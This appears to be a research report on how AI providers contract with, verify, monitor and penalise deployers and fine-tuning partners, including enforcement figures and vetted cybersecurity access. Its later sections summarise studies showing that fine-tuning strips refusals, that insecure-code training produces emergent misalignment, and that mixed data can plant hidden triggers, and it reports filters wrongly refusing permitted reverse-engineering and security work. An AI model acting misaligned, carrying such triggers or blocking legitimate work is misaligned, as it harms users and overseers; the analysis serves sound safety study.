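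Anthropic and OpenAI have both given themselves more discretion to act on violations. According to Rijo's comparison of the old and new wording, Anthropic used to act if it "learn[ed]" of a violation and now acts if it "suspect[s]" one. Its list of responses now includes a warning. Under its earlier *Business Terms*, OpenAI could suspend a customer for breaking its policies only over "repeated or material violations", and it promised reasonable efforts to let the customer fix the problem first. By May 2025 any violation was enough. OpenAI still promised to try to give notice, but it could suspend first where reasonably necessary and would then help restore service once the customer had fixed the problem.

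Acting on suspicion lets a provider stop scammers sooner but also leads it to suspend more honest customers by mistake. Appeals can correct some of these mistakes. In its policy, OpenAI lets customers appeal and promises to work to fix errors. Anthropic's commercial terms require a customer in a dispute to first try to settle it informally for 45 days, which may be longer than a start-up can survive if its product has stopped working. After that, the customer can go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court.

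### Who pays for the harm

The contracts limit what each side can recover from the other. Anthropic's terms cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither side can claim lost profits or other indirect losses. If the small app pays $200 a month, Anthropic could recover at most $2,400 for a breach, which would probably not cover its legal fees. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had the same 12-month limit but did not apply it to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

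The limit does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues. If a deployer's product wrote fraudulent emails that broke the usage policy, and a bank sued Anthropic over them, the deployer would have to defend the case and pay any judgment. OpenAI's 2025 indemnity was wider, covering any claim related to the customer's application, even if the customer had broken no rule.

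An indemnity applies only if a victim traces the harm to the model and sues the provider. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also stated that it created no rights for third parties, so a person who lost money to a deployer's scam could not sue for breach of the agreement.

Providers also offer customers an indemnity that rewards good conduct. OpenAI protects API customers against claims that the models' output infringes somebody's intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, a customer loses this protection if it disabled or ignored the relevant filtering or safety features. A publisher worried about copyright suits therefore has a reason to leave the filters on even if OpenAI wouldn't catch it turning them off. The incentive is weaker for a companionship app, whose likely harms don't involve copyright.

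### Clicked terms and negotiated contracts

Most customers accept standard terms by clicking a button or simply by using the service. The provider alone writes these terms and can change them. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI gave at least 30 days' notice of material changes, while smaller changes took effect as soon as it posted them. A provider that discovers a new kind of misuse can therefore forbid it to thousands of customers within a month. But the terms must suit all of those customers, so they cannot specify how a particular company should test its product.

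Large customers may instead sign an order form, which sets out what they are buying and on what terms. In OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the order form took precedence over everything else, and the usage policy came last. Policy changes did not apply to order forms that both sides had already signed, unless the law required a change or the customer began using a new service. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. A provider's largest partners may therefore be the last to come under a new rule.

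In return, the provider can ask for commitments that no standard form could contain. OpenAI may allow an otherwise prohibited use after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. The permission covers only that partner and that use, and OpenAI may require written terms. Anthropic adapts its restrictions in contracts with some government customers to suit their legal powers. Some standard rules still apply to government customers. The terms that the reseller Carahsoft publishes for US government buyers repeat OpenAI's ban on trading API keys and Anthropic's ban on unapproved resale.

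An order form can also contain a substantial penalty. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that had committed to a minimum spend immediately owed the unpaid remainder if OpenAI ended the contract over a breach. For example, a company that had committed to $1 million and paid $400,000 would owe another $600,000 and receive nothing for it. The penalty shrinks as the customer pays, so it deters breaches most at the start.

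Between these two kinds of contract, Anthropic runs programmes that customers can apply to join, such as one for cybersecurity work. Approved customers get access with adjusted safeguards and may have to accept further terms. A security firm gets access that it could not get by ticking a box and that Anthropic can later withdraw, so it has something to lose. Anthropic avoids negotiating a separate contract with each applicant.

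### Terms that pass through cloud platforms

A customer that reaches Claude through a cloud platform has obligations to two companies. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require it to follow the platform's policies as well as Anthropic's own. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers on Google's platform already required them to answer Anthropic's questions about their identity and use (Anthropic, 2024).

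Anthropic can ask questions of customers who use its models through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, but it usually cannot check the answers because Amazon and Google host the service. The exceptions are what Anthropic calls Covered Models, whose users agree that Anthropic may keep and review their data, even if it had promised them not to retain any. These terms give Anthropic the ability to monitor, and they apply by model instead of by customer, so a long record of good behaviour does not earn an exemption.

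The number of rules grows as a product passes through more companies. Knack (2026), whose software lets businesses build their own applications, lists the outside terms that apply to its AI features. Its AI support feature alone comes with nine documents from Intercom, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Few of Knack's customers are likely to read all nine, since the manufacturers Macaulay studied did not read the back of a single order form.

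Copies also go out of date. The documentation of Databricks, a data-software company, includes an October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). A customer who relied on it would not learn that direct resale of access and law-enforcement uses now need approval. They could then break the rules without knowing it, which penalties do not deter. A platform can avoid this by linking to the current policy.

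### What the provider could verify

Providers can observe what some clauses cover, but for others they rely on what the customer tells them. The table lists the main clauses.

| Requirement | What the provider could check itself | What rests on the customer's word |
|---|---|---|
| No scams, malware or similar content | Requests and answers, where it has access to them | Purpose and permission, for example in security work |
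| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | The product, by opening it | Little, unless the product is private |
| Qualified person reviews high-risk advice | Almost nothing | Whether the review happens and who does it |
| Independent safety limits on machines | Almost nothing without a visit | The design and testing of the equipment |
| No unapproved resale | Public advertisements and unusual traffic | Who is behind the requests |
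| No majority owner in a barred country | Company registers, where they are public | Private holdings and informal control |
| No users in barred countries | The customer's own location | The location of the customer's users |
| No training of rival models | Large, systematic collection of answers | What happens to answers after delivery |

The strictest duties toward end users are among the hardest to verify. A provider can quickly check whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI, but a hospital could skip its doctors' reviews for a year without its API traffic showing it. For a review requirement, p in the compliance condition is close to zero unless the provider asks for records or somebody complains. The requirement still has some value, because a hospital that intends to comply learns what to do, and one that lied about its reviews would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

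### Licences for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. They cannot see users' requests or close their accounts, so their licences depend almost entirely on users' willingness to comply.

Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models released in April 2025, resembles an API provider's terms. Users must follow an acceptable use policy and include the licence with any copies they distribute. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission. Meta does not license the models that handle images to companies based in the European Union, although Europeans may use products that contain them. If a user breaks the licence, Meta may end it, and the user must then delete the model, but Meta has no technical means of enforcing this.

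Some developers don't try to control how their models are used. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short, common open-source software licence with no usage rules. Such models further weaken API providers' threat of a ban, since nobody can cut a deployer off from a model it runs itself.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Providers rarely need a court to enforce their terms, because they can close an account themselves. They do need one to collect money or to stop someone who no longer depends on them. American courts generally uphold terms that a customer accepted with a click, if the customer had fair notice of them.

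In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley nevertheless doubt that AI developers' terms are enforceable. Their argument starts with copyright. A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. But American copyright protects only works by human authors, and automated processes produce a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its answers. If neither has copyright protection, the developer may have nothing to license.

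The developer could still sue for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley reply that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about how broadly this applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence on a database of telephone listings that copyright did not protect, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who accept it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on building rival models are even less likely to survive than rules against harmful use, and they would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts and sought damages or a court order under such terms.

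The argument is strongest against open-weight licences. Someone who receives a copied model from a friend may never have agreed to the licence, and without copyright the developer has little claim against that person. The argument is much weaker for a scammer with an API account, because the provider is selling a service and can refuse to continue whether or not anyone owns the model's answers. A court also has less reason to treat a rule against fraud as an attempt to recreate copyright by contract, because the rule doesn't restrict copying.

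The ban on training rivals falls between the two. OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers ownership of the models' answers but forbid using them to train rival models. A customer could argue that the provider is trying to control the copying of text the customer owns. If that argument succeeded, the provider could still close the account but might be unable to stop a rival model that had already been trained.

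### What the law adds

Statutes can impose duties on a deployer regardless of its contract, and some give rights to people outside the contract. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them technical documentation, which must cover the models' abilities and limits and include the acceptable use policy. The developer still decides most of what the policy forbids.

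The Act can also shift responsibility to the deployer. If a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, that company takes on the duties of the new system's provider. The original supplier must help with information and technical access unless it had clearly specified, for example in its terms, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, for uses such as hiring, until as late as December 2027.

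Fine-tuning partners seldom become responsible for the model itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a business becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes would use a tiny fraction of that. But even small-scale fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards, so the threshold can miss changes that make a model more dangerous.

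California regulates some deployers directly. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to anyone who offers such a chatbot to people in the state, regardless of whose model it runs on. The operator must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. It must also make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and remind users it knows are minors of this at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

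SB 243 partly duplicates Anthropic's rule on disclosure, but it changes who can enforce it. Only Anthropic can enforce its contract against a companionship app that pretends to be human, and Anthropic earns money from the app's traffic. The statute lets an injured user act without knowing which model the app uses. The law doesn't cover people who never used the app, such as those who receive a scammer's messages. They have to rely on ordinary fraud law against someone they may be unable to identify.

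## What providers check and monitor

A customer can usually open an API account without proving its identity, though OpenAI and Anthropic ask for proof in certain cases. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer may have to pass a business check, an identity check or both before it can use particular models or features. For the business check, a firm gives its legal name exactly as officially recorded, its address and a tax number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks, which Anthropic is introducing for a few uses. A customer may face one when it tries to use certain capabilities or during a routine account review. Persona, an outside company, carries out the checks.

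These records show that a firm exists and that a real person applied on its behalf. They don't show what the firm will do with the model, or who owns the firm through a chain of holding companies. The checks make a banned account harder to replace (they raise k in the compliance condition), but only for customers who have to take them. Organised criminals can sometimes pass such checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one group that had collected verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. The best evidence on how strictly AI providers apply their own checks comes from outsiders who signed up to test them.

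Providers also limit how much a new customer can use. OpenAI and Anthropic put API customers in usage tiers, with caps on spending and requests per minute that rise as a customer pays more. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, reports usage caps at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These caps reduce what a dishonest account can earn before the provider notices it. The reseller in the earlier example gained $14 from an account that the provider took six months to close. A cap that halved its monthly earnings would have reduced that gain to $2. The same cap can force an honest start-up to turn users away if it suddenly succeeds.

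Requests reach the provider under the deployer's name. A deployer can attach a code for each of its users, so that the provider can tell an abusive user from the others without learning who that person is. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that OpenAI bans whole organisations when it could use this code to tell the organisation which user had caused concern.

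### Filters, logs and reviewers

Providers check requests and the model's answers with classifiers, which are models that each recognise one kind of content, such as malware. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026), Anthropic runs classifiers on its newer models, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. If one flags a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity matter, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reruns it on an older model, Opus 4.8. The session stays on the older model until the user switches back, so the user can keep working, but with a less capable model. After a backlash, Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

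Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so providers also keep logs. Google keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 90 days, or 60 days for designated models such as Fable and Mythos, according to Ansari. OpenAI can keep an approved customer's content out of its abuse logs, and it also offers a stricter exemption that stops the API from storing responses for later use. Customers with confidential data, such as hospitals and banks, have the strongest case for an exemption, so providers may monitor least the partners they know best.

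People read some of what the classifiers flag, and they need to, because misuse is so rare that most flags can be mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of innocent ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 innocent ones, so about 98 per cent of the flags are mistakes. Blocking or rerouting a single request is a tolerable response to such a flag, but closing the account is tolerable only if a human reviewer or a longer record supports it.

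Ansari rated twenty controls of this kind on monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen use technology that major providers already have in production, but they work only if the deployer cooperates and users have low or medium skill. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, based largely on vendors' documentation and published research. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

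### Vetted access

A penetration tester, who attacks a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, sends much the same requests as a criminal would. Providers have therefore reserved some models, or looser safeguards, for organisations they have approved. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft and Apple, its Mythos Preview model so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced broader access through the company's security product and plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program.

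Since October that programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Tier | Permitted work | Main evidence | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check and a description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing attack tools | Proof of a testing record | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
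| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals can apply only for the Defense tier. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team access with a recognised accreditation in its own name. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or report. A scammer could register a company in a day but would find these requirements harder to meet, so they raise k far more than a tax number does.

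Anthropic also requires members to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software) at least every seven days. Red Team members also need background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Everyone in the programme must accept data retention unless Anthropic has exempted them. Approval changes only the cybersecurity filters, so the biology filters still apply to a security team that also works on biology.

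The strictest rule applies to intermediaries. A member's approval covers work on its own systems and independent bug hunting, but not work for clients. A security firm needs separate approval for each service or product it offers clients. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff use Claude and clients receive only reviewed results, and for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic therefore doesn't offer its loosest safeguards where deployers are hardest to supervise.

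OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI checks the identity of security professionals, who then use specialised versions of its models, according to AgentWiki's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI had also restricted access to a model named Cyber by the end of April 2026, according to headlines collected by the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

The best-documented leak from these programmes came through a contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat, including a third-party contractor for Anthropic, got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment.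 According to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, a spokesperson said the breach stayed within that environment and affected none of Anthropic's own systems.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The user limits and background checks in the October rules reduce that risk, but they apply to Anthropic's customers, and the April leak began with one of its suppliers. Criminals have tried this route too. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with the stated aim of reaching an unreleased Claude model. The group tried more than a dozen ways in, and all failed.

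### Customers behind a cloud platform

When a deployer buys model access through a cloud platform, the provider may see none of the deployer's traffic, and the platform's logging tools may not change that. Ansari notes that for other companies' models on Google's platform, Google writes the log of requests and responses to a database table that the customer owns. Anthropic describes its scanning for child abuse images as a control on the services it runs itself.

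Vetted access lets Anthropic deal directly with companies that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. To get looser cybersecurity filters, such a company must open an account with Anthropic, link its cloud account and prove that it administers the cloud account. On Google's Agent Platform, it must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. The company still pays the platform, but Anthropic now knows who it is and can withdraw the special access itself.

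Anthropic requires human review of automated flags by default, but says that Bedrock doesn't yet support it. For now, the programme's looser filters are available on Bedrock only to organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the logs in cloud space that they control, which could open the programme to others.

### What the enforcement figures contain

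Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The table also gives the figures for the two previous half-years, which Anthropic published in February and August 2025. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
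| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic overturned about one ban in 850 in the latest period. Its rate of wrongful bans is at least that high, because a wrongly banned customer may give up without appealing. A low rate of successful appeals could mean that Anthropic seldom errs, or that its reviewers seldom change their minds. The ban totals also put criminals in the same count as students who broke an age rule, and they don't separate people who chat with Claude from businesses that build on it. They count a person with several banned accounts once for each account.

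The figures also change when the provider changes its methods. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. In August it described matching uploads against known material, and by January it had added classifiers that can also detect new material. The eightfold rise may reflect better detection, more users, more abuse or all of these.

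Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques, so the share among all cyber bans could be quite different.

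Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It divides them into cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers without permission). Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. They include a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations and a group in China's Hunan province that included two undergraduates and targeted about 50.

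OpenAI also publishes case studies, such as *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, but doesn't give the number of accounts. Most of the groups' posts drew little or no response. The operators used ChatGPT directly, so the cases provide little evidence of how well OpenAI supervises businesses that build on its models.

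Some discoveries began outside the provider's own logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company started investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated posts on social media. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Outside leads are valuable because victims and platforms see harm from requests that look harmless on their own, but these leads also show that monitoring had not caught those operations first.

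In several of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole API keys from legitimate businesses and ran attacks under those businesses' names. One extortion group used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A deployer whose key is stolen may be careless, but it isn't an opportunist, and banning it would punish the victim of a theft. Anthropic requires keys for vetted access to expire after seven days. The same rule would probably have cut both campaigns short, unless the thieves could also steal the replacement keys.

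None of these figures gives the chance of detection, p in the compliance condition, which is the share of offenders who are caught. Suppose all 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic reported banning were offenders. It would have caught 90 per cent of offenders if it missed about 160,000 others, but only 10 per cent if it missed 13 million. No provider publishes an estimate of how many offenders it missed.

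The same problem affects claims of success. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, but Anthropic can measure this only for campaigns it recognises. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI traced the earliest activity in a campaign it had disrupted to the first week of July. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and credits this partly to their safeguards, but access to Mythos was restricted, which would reduce misuse whatever the filters did.

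### Legitimate developers caught by the filters

In autumn 2026 many people used AI coding tools for reverse engineering, which means taking a program or device apart to learn how it works. They replaced the software on smart televisions or revived gadgets their makers had abandoned. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that by November Claude Code was refusing such work and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had received warnings, restrictions or bans. One user who had worked on Samsung televisions lost an account for "cyber abuse".

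KIberblick noted that neither company officially prohibited reverse engineering. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on social media that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and that OpenAI was fixing them, though this did not help customers who had lost their accounts. Koebler thought big technology companies were using the restrictions to protect one another. Gogineni's explanation seems likelier, because filters that look for attacks on software will also catch people who study software for other reasons.

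KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes another developer, who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, then stopped and referred him to the programme for exceptions. He finished the work with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic's usage policy allows security work on systems one owns, but the filter had no information about who owned the project. The policy also states that a block isn't in itself a violation.

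KIberblick adds that, according to the FBI, attackers prefer models without such safeguards. If so, strict filters would mostly drive away defenders. Anthropic's September report weakens that argument because it describes spies and extortionists who went to considerable trouble to use Claude. Still, defenders who learn to work with open-weight models have less to lose from a ban, which raises w in the compliance condition.

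Anthropic deliberately limited Claude's copying of video games, and it confirmed the new limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. In late October, users published what they said was the text of the rule, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*. According to that text, Claude should build original games but shouldn't recreate a specific existing one. The rule seems to respond to a flood of cloned games and to extortionists' threats to copy a demo and finish the game before its developer could.

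The rule also stopped studios from working on games that clients had hired them to make. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to developers, Anthropic offered no exemption. Anthropic has built a way for penetration testers to prove that they have a client's permission, but it had no equivalent for contractors with a game owner's permission.

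### Notice, explanation and a person to ask

Bans cause more anger than blocks, chiefly because of how the provider handles them. In April 2026 an organisation wrote in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that its administrators couldn't see its usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. They wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or satellites had caused the ban, and had "radio silence" from every channel they tried. The developer on OpenAI's forum also complained of unexplained bans, lost prepaid credit and a lack of support. These are one-sided accounts, and either customer may have broken a rule without saying so. But the complaint about silence fits Anthropic's process, which doesn't promise a warning before every suspension and requires a banned customer to log in to its banned account to reach the appeal form.

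Providers have a reason to explain little, because a precise explanation that helps an honest firm fix its product also tells a scammer what to change. A provider can be more open once it knows which of the two it is dealing with, so identity checks could lead to better treatment as well as stricter control.

Vetted access partly does this. Members agree to the monitoring before it starts, and in the studies of firms, monitoring agreed in advance did the least damage. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence. In an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* rules, Anthropic admitted that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work.

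Still, members deal mostly with a procedure. A firm that wants to serve clients must give Anthropic a security contact and the name of a company officer who signs off. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic's approval notice to one member, came from a no-reply address. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Only customers with a negotiated contract can count on an account team that knows them. For everyone else, the closest they have to a named contact may be an employee who happens to answer on social media, as Gogineni did. The organisation banned in April also wrote to an Anthropic employee on social media but got no reply.

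## Fine-tuning partners: what tests show and what the provider can check

A fine-tuning partner changes the model, while a customer that only sends requests can misuse it but not change it. The provider usually carries out the training, an arrangement known as hosted fine-tuning. The customer first prepares examples, each a short conversation with general instructions, a user's message and the answer the customer would like the model to give. A hospital might pair several hundred sets of doctors' notes with good summaries of them.

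The customer uploads examples and picks a base model. The provider then adjusts the weights of a private copy until its answers resemble those in the examples. The customer receives the job's status and the new model's name, according to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*. The customer uses that name in API requests until it deletes the model or OpenAI turns the model off, as a developer explains in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*.

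The fine-tuned copy stays on the provider's or a cloud platform's computers. Microsoft does not let customers of one Azure service download the models they have fine-tuned.

A partner that receives the weights can train the model on its own computers, where the provider sees neither the data nor the result. The partner also keeps the model if the two firms fall out. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can do the same. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have labels showing that someone removed their refusals.

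A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that fine-tuning through an API brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That fairly describes what a customer can do to a model, but a provider that hosts the fine-tuned copy can still test it, monitor it and switch it off.

### Who may fine-tune

OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out the timetable for closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model cannot start. Since 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days cannot start new training jobs. Active customers can do so until 6 January 2027. The models on offer are older ones, such as GPT-4o mini. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI offered a second method, in which a customer's own scoring program rewards good answers, only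 on o4-mini. It scheduled that model's retirement for 23 October 2026.

Existing copies run until OpenAI retires the model they came from. The relationship therefore has an end date, which makes the threat of losing it a weaker deterrent. In the compliance condition, each unit of yearly profit at risk is worth 9 to a partner with δ = 0.9 and no expected end date. If the copy will run for only one more year, each unit is worth 0.9.

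Customers of Microsoft's Foundry can fine-tune several open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Microsoft listed as public previews in May 2026. A ban there would harm a partner less, because it could download the same base model and train it elsewhere.

### How harmless data can weaken a model

Qi, Zeng and colleagues first drew wide attention to the problem in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share that received a 5, the most harmful score.

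| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that training on helpful answers may make a model more willing to help with anything, or may overwrite some of what it had learned about refusing. The damage was uneven, and safeguards against malware and fraud, which are among the main concerns with dishonest deployers, were consistently among the weakest after fine-tuning.

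Adding 500 examples of refusals to the Alpaca training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent, and OpenAI's safety measures at the time did not stop the job.

OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo for retirement, and it now runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. The exact figures from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current models. But the general result has held up, and later work found a stranger version of it.

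Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The model then became misaligned on tasks unrelated to code, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. It argued that AI should enslave humans and gave users malicious advice. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in a talk of the same name that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for and given a reason for.

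Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London got higher rates of misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that others have since produced the effect in many model families, sometimes with harmless or unrelated data.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. A law firm or a hospital is unlikely to do better, even if it reads every training example before uploading it.

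Ordinary business data may be less dangerous than the headline rates suggest. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model appeared misaligned on the usual test after training on several real, benign datasets. The researchers then read the answers and concluded that the test was counting responses it should not have. This criticism applies to how misalignment on unrelated topics is measured, and it doesn't undermine Qi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models refuse fewer harmful requests.

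### When adding clean data makes things worse

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a few bad examples in a training file can do more harm when many clean examples are added. In one experiment, they told a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word, still answered in English. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

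Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists showed that the number task did not require German, which left the name as the explanation. With only Michael's lists, training could not separate the effect of the name from that of the task.

The effect was weaker when the model was trained on harmful behaviour, in this case answers that cheat to satisfy a scoring rule, under an instruction that invited cheating. When all 970 examples were cheating answers, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, against 4.3 per cent for the model without this training. When 20 per cent were cheating answers and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers, the share rose to 15.7 per cent. For the same model under an ordinary instruction, it was 4.5 per cent, so a routine test would have found almost nothing.

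Clarke and colleagues used small language models and built the harmful data on purpose, so it is unclear how often a real partner's data would behave this way. But because a file's effect depends on what else goes into the training, their results are a good reason not to treat a file as safe just because it looks safe, or even because a model trained on it alone behaved well.

### What each check can catch

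*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three existing defences: filtering the training data, testing the trained model and moderating its use. A provider can also decide whom to admit and when to delete a copy.

A provider first decides which customers to admit, before it receives any training data. OpenAI's current rule admits customers based on past use instead of trustworthiness, so it would accept a careless firm that has fine-tuned models for years and refuse a careful newcomer. As a side effect, the rule makes bans much harder to get around than they are for ordinary API access, because a customer that loses its account cannot open another and resume training. Identity checks would stop some scammers, but not a hospital whose data unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards.

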